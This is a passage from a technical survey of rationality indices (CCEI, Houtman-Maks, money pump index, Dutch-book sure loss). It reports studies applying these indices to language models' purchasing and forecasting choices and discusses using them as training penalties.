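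$$U(x_1, x_2) = \min\{\, 5 + 490\,(x_1 + x_2 - 9.89),\; \tfrac12 x_1 + x_2 \,\}.$$

An agent with this function badly needs about 9.9 units in total, and once it has them it values good 2 twice as highly as good 1. Agent 2's second purchase has a utility of 9.9, the most it could afford. Its first purchase has a utility of 5. It could have got the same utility from 9.89 units of good 2, so it overspent by 11 cents, and the CCEI reflects this overspending. But with the full 10 dollars it could have bought ten units of good 2, for a utility of 10, and the CCEI doesn't reflect the five units of utility it lost.

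The index also misses some violations. If Agent 2 had bought ten units of good 2 rather than 9.9, its two bundles would have cost exactly the same at the first prices. The purchases would still violate GARP, but any cut in the budget, however small, would remove the violation, so the CCEI would be 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from continuous distributions, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and budget at the time. A language model that can see its earlier purchases may not meet the last condition.

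### Altering some choices and leaving the rest

Shrinking every budget by the same fraction changes more than necessary when only one purchase is inconsistent with the rest. Polisson and Quah describe the CCEI as one way of summarising a list of fractions, one for each budget. Varian's index lets these fractions differ and is based on the set that shrinks the budgets least overall, for instance on average. The Houtman-Maks index allows only fractions of 1 or 0, so each choice is either kept or discarded, and gives the largest share of choices that are consistent with one another.

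*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example in which these measures differ. Alice and Bob each have a budget of 1 to spend in each of ten periods. Good 1 costs 1/3 and good 2 costs 1 in odd periods, and both cost 1/2 in even periods. Alice and Bob share the same two sets of tastes. Under the first, they spend 10% of the budget on good 1 and 90% on good 2, and under the second they do the reverse. Alice follows the first set in every period but the last, while Bob switches every period.

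| Agent | CCEI | Varian's index (average fraction) | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Alice | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Bob | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Alice and Bob have the same CCEI because the same pair of bundles produces the inconsistency in both records. To make Alice's record consistent, we need only shrink her last budget to 60% or discard that purchase. For Bob's, we must shrink the budgets in all five odd periods to 80% or discard half his purchases. The Houtman-Maks index therefore rates Alice as more consistent than Bob, but it can't distinguish Agent 1 from Agent 2, since discarding either purchase repairs both records. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, also notes that computing the index is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large set of choices. Polisson and Quah say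 the CCEI is popular mainly because it is easy to calculate.

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed the swaps index in 2015 for choices from a menu of separate options, where there is no budget to shrink. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2018) describes how it works. We take a ranking of all the options and count, for each choice, how many options on the menu rank above the one the agent picked. We add up these counts, weighting each choice by how often it occurs, and then search for the ranking with the lowest total.

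Suppose a travel-booking agent compares five hotels in pairs, and all ten choices fit a single ranking. We then offer it all five hotels at once. If it books its second favourite, the unweighted total is one swap. If it books the hotel it ranked last, the total is four, and no other ranking gives a lower total. The Houtman-Maks index would discard one choice in either case. However, the swap total counts the better hotels the agent passed over and ignores how much better they were, so three that are barely better count as much as three that are far better. The method can't be applied directly to budgets, which contain infinitely many bundles. Apesteguia and Ballester also worked out a version for expected-utility preferences over a finite set of options.

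### Is a higher CCEI more rational?

Echenique found at least 70 empirical studies that used the CCEI, and most of them interpret a score of 0.8 as a sign that the agent wasted 20% of its income. Echenique questions this interpretation, because wasting money means paying more than necessary for something. The agent can't have overpaid for the utility it was maximising, because no utility function fits its choices. The 20% can't be what it overpaid for its bundles either, because that amount can be different. In one of Echenique's examples, an agent with a CCEI of 0.8 spends 1 dollar on each of two bundles. If it had bought each bundle at the other one's prices, it would have spent 1.30 dollars in total instead of 2, a saving of 35%.

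Such savings need not indicate a mistake. Polisson and Quah imagine a shopper who buys one unit of each of two foods in an ordinary week, when both cost 1, and two units of each during a festival, when both cost 2. Swapping the two purchases would have reduced the total cost from 10 to 8. But the shopper's choices satisfy GARP, and the shopper may care more about food during the festival.

Polisson and Quah interpret a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that, whatever well-behaved utility function we try, the agent could have saved nearly 20% on at least one occasion and been just as well off. Echenique accepts this interpretation and recommends that other researchers adopt the wording. This wording is much weaker than the usual one. Over 25 purchases, a score of 0.8 could result from one expensive lapse or a dozen. Polisson and Quah also mention Paweł Dziewulski's psychological interpretation, in which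 the index reflects how poorly the agent tells similar bundles apart.

Echenique also objects to ranking agents by their scores. Alice and Bob are one example. In another, an agent spends 60% of its budget on good 1 and 40% on good 2, then switches to 60% on good 3 and 40% on good 4. A second agent makes the same switch with shares of 90% and 10%. At the prices Echenique chose, the first agent's CCEI is about 0.43 and the second's is about 0.48. The second agent scores higher even though it is less stable by Echenique's measure, the straight-line distance between an agent's two sets of budget shares, which is 1.02 for the first agent and 1.28 for the second.

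This example is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how we measure distance. If we measure instability by the share of spending that moved, the two agents are equally unstable, since both move their entire budget to different goods. The case of Alice and Bob doesn't have this problem, because both switch between the same two sets of tastes, and Bob switches far more often.

Echenique argues that even where the CCEI ranks agents correctly, equal differences in the score don't represent equal differences in behaviour. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 may reflect a much larger or smaller change in the agent's stability than a rise from 0.80 to 0.85. This matters when averaging the scores of several models or fitting a straight line through them.

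Polisson and Quah see no "interpretive difficulties" with the CCEI. The index does have a clear meaning, since it gives the size of an agent's worst lapse under whichever utility function makes that lapse smallest. This is useful to know, but it doesn't answer the objection about ranking, because it doesn't measure how consistent the agent usually is.

### CCEI scores of language models

The best-known scores for a language model come from the 2023 experiment in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. GPT-3.5 divided 100 points between two goods at each of 25 sets of prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each of the four pairings 100 times at a sampling temperature of 0. They also recruited 347 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to the standard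 task or one of two variants.

One variant changed only how the prompt stated prices. It gave the number of points one unit would cost, whereas the standard prompt gave the number of units one point would buy. The other variant replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options.

| Domain | People, standard task | GPT-3.5, standard task | GPT-3.5, points per unit | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
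|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard task, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain had no violations. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 made little difference to the scores, although the model gave more invalid answers. Rewording the prices lowered the scores a lot, even though the budgets were the same. People's scores also fell in the variants, but by less.

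An agent can average a CCEI of 0.90 while practically ignoring prices, as GPT-3.5 did in one version of the risk task. An agent that responds sensibly to prices buys relatively less of an asset when it is relatively expensive. The correlation between relative prices and relative purchases was −0.98 in the standard task, but −0.05 when prices were given in points per unit. The researchers suspect that the model was then falling back on even splits, which are common in text about dividing things.

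*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models, again with 25 budgets and 100 runs per condition. In the standard condition, the model answered one question at a time and could see the earlier rounds. The variants put all 25 questions in one prompt or offered 21 fixed options per question.

| Model | Task | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | 21 options |
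|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

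The two large models scored near the maximum in every format, but the two small ones did not. Qwen's score in the risk task fell by almost a quarter when all the questions were presented together. A small model's CCEI therefore depends partly on how the questions are presented. In all three formats the model made its 25 choices within one conversation, so even a perfect score doesn't measure whether it would choose consistently across separate conversations.

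Wang and colleagues also gave the models personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant effect on the CCEI. In a second set of tasks, which included bargaining and sharing games, personas significantly changed the models' choices in 36% of comparisons. A persona can change a model's preferences without making them less consistent, and because the CCEI is computed separately for each persona, such a change doesn't affect it. The lack of effect on the CCEI is hard to reconcile with Wen's finding that specialist personas reduced compliance with GARP. Differences in the models and prompts may explain the discrepancy, but nobody has compared the two designs directly.

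The CCEIs in Seror's study of moral choices are far lower, ranging from 0.167 to 0.417. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In 160 further rounds, each model had to choose one of 100 sets of answers. A linear constraint, like a budget, determined which sets were possible, so moving one answer in a given direction limited how far the others could move.

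These scores are not comparable with those from the shopping tasks. Seror drew the 100 options at random from all those that met the constraint, so the option a consistent model would rank highest was often missing, and the model had to choose another. Seror therefore treats the scores as lower bounds and compares each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options. Two models scored higher than at least 99% of their simulated counterparts, and five more scored higher than at least 95%. If all 39 models had chosen at random, we would expect about two to reach the 95% mark, so seven is evidence of some structure in the choices, though not in those of most models.

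Even within this study, the raw score is a poor guide. GPT-4o and the tiny Llama-3.2-1B both had a CCEI of 0.333. About 30% of random choosers scored at least as high as GPT-4o on its menus, but only 4.5% scored at least as high as Llama on its menus, so Llama passed the test and GPT-4o failed. Anyone who reports a CCEI should also report what random choice would have scored on the same menus.

All of these models are now old. The larger ones had reached the top of the scale in the two-good tasks by 2025, so such tasks are unlikely to reveal differences between their successors.

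### Measuring the distance from expected utility

The agent that bet on tomorrow's weather bought payoffs of (3, 2) when a rain dollar cost twice as much as a dry dollar, and (20, 30) when the dry dollar cost twice as much. Its purchases satisfy GARP but not SARSEU, so its CCEI is a perfect 1 even though it doesn't maximise expected utility.

Shrinking budgets can't measure this failure. As Echenique and colleagues point out, expected utility constrains how an agent responds to relative prices, so what needs correcting is the slope of the budget line, not its level. Their index, called $e^*$, is the smallest such correction. (The $e$ here is the size of an error, so 0 is perfect.) Suppose the agent knows the true probabilities $\mu^*$. We allow it to act on slightly different probabilities $\mu^t$ at each purchase $t$, as long as the odds between any two states $s$ and $r$ stay within a factor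 of $1 + e$ of the true odds:

$$\frac{1}{1+e} \;\le\; \frac{\mu^t_s / \mu^t_r}{\mu^*_s / \mu^*_r} \;\le\; 1 + e.$$

The index $e^*$ is the smallest $e$ at which a single concave utility function fits every purchase.

If the forecast gives an even chance of rain, the agent above has an $e^*$ of 1. Its first purchase makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as a dry day, and its second only if a dry day is at least twice as likely as rain. The smallest change that makes both purchases consistent is to double the odds of rain for the first and the odds of a dry day for the second. Echenique and colleagues prove that we could equally suppose that the agent misread relative prices by up to the same factor, or that its utility in each state fluctuated by that much. All three explanations give the same $e^*$, so we can't tell from the index which kind of error the agent made.

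They computed $e^*$ for 3,724 people in three earlier online experiments. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out. Only five people had an $e^*$ of 0. The medians in the three experiments were 2.73, 2.53 and 2.08, so a typical subject's choices fit expected utility only if the subject treated even odds as roughly three to one, or more uneven, on at least one budget. Among the 795 people with a perfect CCEI, $e^*$ varied as widely as it did among everyone else.

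Much of this gap comes from subjects putting more money into the more expensive account. They did this on six to nine of their 25 budgets, on average, although swapping the two amounts would have given them the same chances of the same payoffs for less money. Such choices can satisfy GARP. Echenique and colleagues also simulated agents that chose at random but never made this mistake, and these agents had a much lower $e^*$ than the real subjects.

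The size of $e^*$ depends heavily on the worst choice and on the prices the tester used. In one of the experiments, 172 of the 1,119 subjects had an $e^*$ of exactly 3.59. For all of them, the largest correction was on a single budget where one account cost 4.59 times as much as the other. A different set of budgets would have given them different scores. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for the possibility that subjects misperceived prices, their statistical test rejected expected utility for at most 30%, 11% and 21% of the subjects in the three experiments, and these figures changed a lot with the assumed amount of misperception.

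In 2020 Polisson, Quah and Ludovic Renou adapted the CCEI to expected utility by shrinking the budgets until an expected-utility function, concave or not, fits the choices. In the experiment with 1,119 subjects, the median was 0.889 for the ordinary CCEI and 0.730 for this stricter version. The adapted CCEI can disagree sharply with $e^*$. One subject always kept the two accounts almost equal but often put slightly more into the more expensive one. This subject's adapted CCEI was a perfect 1, but $e^*$ was 4.39 because the response to prices, though tiny, was in the wrong direction. Another subject had a much lower, and so better, $e^*$ of 0.62 but an adapted CCEI of only 0.70.

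### An index that can serve as a training penalty

Andrews wants a measure that developers could use to train a model to be more consistent, and for this purpose proposes an index $E$ based on SARSEU. To compute $E$, we count one of the axiom's pairs of payoffs only if the payoff on the left is larger by a wide enough margin, so that

$$e \cdot (\text{payoff on the left}) > \text{payoff on the right}.$$

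As with the CCEI, lowering $e$ removes comparisons, and $E$ is the largest $e$ between 0 and 1 at which no violation remains. The rain example violates SARSEU through the pairs (3, 2) and (30, 20). Lowering $e$ to 2/3 removes both, since two thirds of 3 is 2 and two thirds of 30 is 20. So $E$ is 2/3, and the penalty, $1 - E$, is 1/3.

Suppose training gradually changes the agent's first purchase while the prices, its 8-token budget and its second purchase stay the same. The agent supplies its own probabilities here, so the right comparison is with the version of $e^*$ for subjective probabilities, which is positive exactly when the purchases violate SARSEU.

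| First purchase (rain, dry) | $E$ | Penalty $1 - E$ | $e^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0.67 | 0.33 | positive |
| (2.8, 2.4) | 0.86 | 0.14 | the same |
| (2.7, 2.6) | 0.96 | 0.04 | the same |
| (2.6, 2.8) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

$E$ rises steadily because it is calculated from ratios between payoffs, which change gradually as the payoffs do. But $e^*$ depends only on the order of the payoffs. As long as the rain payoff is the larger one in the first purchase, removing the conflict with the second purchase takes the same correction to prices or beliefs, whether the payoffs differ by a whole token or a hundredth of one. When the order flips, the conflict disappears and $e^*$ drops straight to zero.

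Developers usually train a model by making many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces a penalty. With $1 - E$ as the penalty, an adjustment that moves the first purchase from (3, 2) to (2.8, 2.4) reduces it, so training continues in that direction. With $e^*$, the same adjustment leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty doesn't steer training towards the improvement. Andrews proves that $E$ is continuous in the agent's choices at fixed prices if every payoff is positive, and that it equals 1 exactly when the purchases satisfy SARSEU. The CCEI is also continuous, so $1 - \text{CCEI}$ could serve as a penalty for violations of GARP, with prices drawn at random to avoid ties.

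The proposal is theoretical so far. The nearest evidence Andrews cites is from Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), who trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP and found that it then predicted real consumers' choices substantially better. This result shows that consistent data can be useful in training, but not what a model would learn from being penalised for its own inconsistency.

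A model trained on $1 - E$ alone might learn to hedge. In the table, the penalty shrinks as the agent's two payoffs become more equal, although its beliefs about rain may be just as unstable. An agent that always buys the same payoff in every state satisfies SARSEU at any prices, because an extremely cautious expected-utility maximiser could make the same choices. Training could therefore produce a model that never takes a risk and has no consistent beliefs about rain.

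## How much money inconsistent choices can lose

We can also measure a departure by how much money someone could take from the agent because of it. If the agent's probabilities are inconsistent, a bettor can make a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens. If its preferences run in a circle, a trader can use it as a money pump, offering trades that the agent accepts one by one until it has less than it started with. Doubling the bets doubles the loss, so we have to divide the loss by some measure of the size of the bets or trades, and the choice of measure can change which agent looks worse.

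### The largest sure loss

Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and the chance of no rain at 0.5. If it is willing to bet at those probabilities, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay $1, so the agent loses $0.10 whether or not it rains.

Probabilities are coherent if some probability function fits all of them. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that an agent's probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, assuming it will take either side of any bet at those probabilities. If a probability function fits, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that function, so no combination of bets can make money in every outcome. To prove the other direction, we can treat each list of probabilities as a point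 in space. The coherent points form a convex shape, so a flat plane can separate the shape from any point outside it. The tilt of that plane gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

A computer can search for the best Dutch book directly. Let $p_i$ be the agent's probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The largest sure loss is

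$$L(p) = \max_{b} \; \min_{j} \; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i), \quad \text{where } \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$, the minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest worst-case profit the bettor can get by choosing the stakes. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Against the rain agent, the best stakes are half a unit against each event. The bettor then gains $-\tfrac12(1-0.6) - \tfrac12(0-0.5) = 0.05$ if it rains and $-\tfrac12(0-0.6) - \tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.05$ if it doesn't.

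Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could make the profit as large as they liked. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books against language model agents, records only whether one exists. Andrews proposes the version with the limit, $L(p)$, as a graded penalty. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that $L(p)$ is also the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single probability. The nearest coherent probabilities to 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.55 and 0.45, so the distance is 0.05.

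The program runs quickly only if the list of possible outcomes is short. Ten unrelated yes-or-no events have 1,024 joint outcomes, and Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete in general. Testers therefore tend to check small groups of related events, which can miss a Dutch book that involves more events than any one group contains.

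### What to divide the loss by

The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane started from a gambling practice in which each side sets aside enough money to cover its bets. Their *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998) divides the sure loss by the amount that one side or the other has set aside. Their later *Measures of incoherence* (2002) uses six measures. These compare the loss with what the agent puts at risk, what the bettor puts at risk, or the stakes themselves, using either the total across the separate bets or the largest single amount.

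The rain agent can be compared with one that gives each of the ten horses in a race a 12% chance of winning. This second agent would pay 12 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a particular horse wins, so it would pay $1.20 for tickets on all ten. Only one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses 20 cents.

| Loss divided by | Rain agent | Race agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total stake | 0.10 / 2 = 0.050 | 0.20 / 10 = 0.020 |
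| Total the agent puts at risk | 0.10 / 1.10 = 0.091 | 0.20 / 1.20 = 0.167 |
| Total the bettor puts at risk | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 | 0.20 / 8.80 = 0.023 |
| Largest single stake | 0.10 / 1 = 0.100 | 0.20 / 1 = 0.200 |
| Most the agent risks on one ticket | 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.167 | 0.20 / 0.12 = 1.667 |
| Most the bettor risks on one ticket | 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.200 | 0.20 / 0.88 = 0.227 |

The race agent loses a sixth of the money it pays, but anyone betting against it has to cover nearly 9 dollars of possible payouts to win 20 cents. Someone protecting an agent's money would therefore worry more about the race agent, while a bettor with limited funds would prefer to bet against the rain agent.

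Measures based on money at risk don't distinguish small errors from large ones when an agent bets on an impossible event. An agent that gives such an event a probability of 0.01 will pay a cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. It loses everything it put at risk, a loss rate of 100%, and the rate would be the same if it had given the event a probability of 0.5. Per unit of stake, the losses are 0.01 and 0.5, which seems more sensible. Schervish and colleagues concluded that measures based on the stakes had better mathematical properties on balance, although they had not found a practical betting interpretation for them.

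The choice between adding up the stakes and taking the largest also affects what the measure means. With the total stake, the measure is the largest correction any one probability needs, which is 5 percentage points for the rain agent and 2 for the race agent. With the largest single stake, it is the sum of all the corrections, which is 10 points for the rain agent and 20 for the race agent. An agent with one error and an agent with many errors of the same size could therefore score the same on the first measure but very differently on the second. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) compares betting-loss and distance measures of an agent's overall incoherence, and argues that one betting measure and its matching distance measure work best.

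### The money pump index

Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum applied the same idea to purchases in 2011. When an agent's purchases violate GARP, a trader could profit from the cycle by buying each bundle at the prices that make it cheap and selling it to the agent at the prices at which the agent chose it. For a cycle of $n$ purchases, each revealed preferred to the next, with $x^{n+1}$ standing for $x^1$, the money pump index is the trader's profit as a share of what the agent spent:

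$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k \cdot (x^k - x^{k+1})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k \cdot x^k}.$$

Here is the index for the two agents whose CCEIs were 0.80 and 0.99.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays the trader | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 9.90 = 19.90 |
| Trader pays for the bundles | 8 + 8 = 16 | 9.90 + 5 = 14.90 |
| Trader's profit | 4 | 5 |
| Money pump index | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.99 |

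A higher CCEI is better and a higher money pump index is worse, so the two indices rank the agents in opposite orders. Cutting the budgets by 1% breaks Agent 2's cycle at its first comparison, so the gap in the second comparison doesn't affect its CCEI. The money pump index adds up both gaps. Agent 2 passed over a bundle that was 0.10 cheaper in the first comparison and one that was 4.90 cheaper in the second, and the trader collects both amounts.

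Both rankings are valid. The CCEI is more relevant if we suspect that the agent misjudges prices slightly, because a 1% misjudgement could explain Agent 2's cycle. The money pump index is more relevant if we want to know how much money the agent could lose through the cycle, provided the trader can obtain both bundles at both sets of prices. No trader could exploit the cycle in a shop where prices change once and never change back.

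The money pump index is positive whenever purchases violate GARP, so it detects the ties that the CCEI misses. But Andrews notes that it can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly. If Agent 2 had bought 10 units of good 2 on the second occasion, the index would be 5/20, or 0.25. If the agent had bought 10.01 units, that bundle would have been too expensive at the first prices, so there would be no cycle and the index would be 0. A developer who used the index as a training penalty would see the penalty vanish after a change of 0.01 units, even though the agent still switches completely from one good to the other.

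A larger set of purchases may contain many cycles. Echenique, Lee and Shum averaged over them, but in 2013 Bart Smeulders and colleagues showed that this average is hard to compute for large data sets. They suggested using the worst or the mildest cycle instead, which a computer can find quickly.

### Betting against language models

Forecasts are a natural place to look for Dutch books because a tester can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in a prediction market that opens at the model's probabilities. In this market, a trader who moves the probability of an event from $p$ to $p'$ receives $\log p' - \log p$ dollars if the event happens and $\log(1-p') - \log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. A negative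 amount means the trader pays. Because the price moves as the trader bets, the trader can't multiply the profit by betting more, so the measure needs no separate limit on stakes.

For an event and its negation, with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the largest guaranteed profit is

$$-2 \log\left( \sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b} \right).$$

The formula gives a profit of about 1 cent for the rain agent's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. It gives about 6 cents for a forecaster that assigns 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its negation, even though both pairs are 10 points away from a total of 1 and have the same largest sure loss per unit of total stake, 0.05. The profits differ because the logarithm is sensitive to small probabilities. Raising 0.01 to 0.06 multiplies the odds by about six, while moving from 0.5 to 0.45 hardly changes them. Whether this sensitivity is an advantage depends on the use; an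 insurer, for example, would care a great deal about the difference between 1% and 6%.

Paleka and colleagues took forecasting questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a model generate logically related ones, and asked the forecaster each question separately. They tested forecasters built on eight models with ten kinds of check. They counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit was at least 1 cent, so a failing forecaster is at least about as inconsistent as the rain agent. The table gives the failure rates on five of the checks for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

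| What the check requires | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 27% | 18% |
| "P and Q" fits the probabilities of P and of Q | 24% | 23% |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

Some of these checks are much easier to pass than others. The ones that o1-mini failed least allow a range of answers, while the negation check requires two probabilities to add up to exactly 1. The failure rates therefore don't show that the model was better at reasoning about implication than about negation.

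Newer models still have the problem, although its size varies greatly. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They asked about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a separate conversation. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either one. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 higher. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.011 per unit of total stake by splitting the stake equally over three bets.

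The largest sure loss per unit of total stake averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest of any model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the highest. So for a typical stock and date, no coherent set of probabilities came within about 20 percentage points of all of Mistral's answers. The models were much closer in accuracy. Their mean Brier scores, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

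Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's sure loss. The model gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, and averaging the attempts reduced the loss only modestly. The loss almost disappeared when the prompt asked about all 14 events at once, so the model could produce coherent probabilities when it was given the related questions together. Irrelevant remarks increased the loss. Adding that the user was "feeling really optimistic about this" had one of the biggest effects, and even a remark about having had coffee that morning raised it. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the loss, but telling the model to count these frequencies itself increased it.

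These scores depend on which events the tester asks about, because adding an event can raise the largest sure loss but never lower it. In a separate comparison with the number of events held constant, the loss was also higher when the events were more tightly linked. A model that scores 0.002 on one set of questions therefore isn't necessarily more coherent than a model that scores 0.01 on another.

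According to Andrews, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper showed in 2025 that people could exploit language models directly, using Dutch books built from the models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps built from their intransitive rankings. The researchers' remedy was to correct the models' outputs rather than retrain the models.

Part of the inconsistency may come from how models learn. Dragonevskiy imagines training text by two writers, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Suppose the first wrote 80% of the formal text and the second wrote 80% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal conversation and 0.2 in a casual one. A bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents in the casual conversation, sell an identical ticket for 80 cents in the formal one,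 and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly. Its probabilities are correct as predictions about text, and become a mistake only when people treat them as the model's probability that the claim is true, since the user's choice of style is no evidence about that.

### Does getting closer to coherence help?

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's data, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the average guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. The correlations varied widely between individual checks. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional-probability check in the last row of the table, but 0.60 on one question set and −0.36 on the other for the negation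 check. Better models may be better at both tasks, so these correlations don't show that making a given model more coherent would make it more accurate.

A mathematical result seems to show that making an agent's probabilities coherent also makes them more accurate. If we replace incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, measured by straight-line distance, the total squared error falls in every possible outcome. The rain agent's total squared error is 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. Changing its probabilities to 0.55 for rain and 0.45 for no rain reduces these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. The agent becomes slightly more accurate in both cases without learning anything about the weather.

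When Paleka and colleagues tried a repair of this kind, however, accuracy did not reliably improve. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini a question along with some related ones, adjusted the answers until they were consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably on other checks. The accuracy result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the total over all the related questions. If it rains, the rain agent's move from 0.6 to 0.55 makes its answer to the rain question worse, but its answer to the other question improves by more. A user who asked just one of the two questions may therefore be worse off. The guaranteed gain is also only 0.005 in this example.

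In 2017, the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel examined whether it is always better to be less incoherent. They found that some ways of becoming less incoherent are guaranteed to improve accuracy, provided that the measures of incoherence and inaccuracy suit each other, but that others are not. If the rain agent moves in a straight line from 0.6 and 0.5 towards 0.55 and 0.45, each step reduces both its sure loss and its total squared error, whether or not it rains. But it could instead become coherent by switching to 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain. Nobody could then make a Dutch book against it, but if it rained, its total squared error would be 1.62, about four times what it was before. It could also lose more money. If rain really has a 60% chance, a bettor who buys rain tickets from this agent at 10 cents each will make an average of 50 cents a ticket. The sure loss includes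 only what a bettor can guarantee winning from the agent without knowing anything about the weather.

Training a model to reduce its sure loss carries the same danger. Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a program that looked for the most profitable bets against them. The sure loss from bets on a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the models ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration, the match between probabilities and actual frequencies, to the training objective prevented this without reducing task accuracy. An agent that is completely certain of one outcome is always coherent, even when it is wrong, and a larger model with 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly coherent partly by being nearly certain of most of its answers.

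### Does a possible loss make an agent irrational?

Arguments against circular preferences usually start with an example. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then make two free swaps, pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and a penny less.

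An agent that foresees its later trades can avoid this. It knows that it would swap an onion slice for mushroom. Accepting onion in place of pineapple would therefore leave it with mushroom, which it likes less than pineapple, so it refuses. It has paid a penny for a slice it prefers and has lost nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in a book-length defence of money-pump arguments, accepts that foresight blocks this standard version but argues that other versions work even on agents with foresight.

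In one such version, the agent holds an onion slice. A trader says he will offer to swap it for pineapple and, if the agent refuses, for mushroom. The agent can also pay a penny now to receive no offers. It knows that it would accept the mushroom slice if it refused the pineapple, so the first offer is in effect a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and it would take the pineapple. But it likes pineapple less than onion, so it pays the penny to keep its onion slice, which it could have kept for free by refusing both offers. The agent loses the penny because it foresees its own later choice. It could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to refuse both offers and then doing so, but Gustafsson argues that this solution faces problems once we specify how such an agent would choose.

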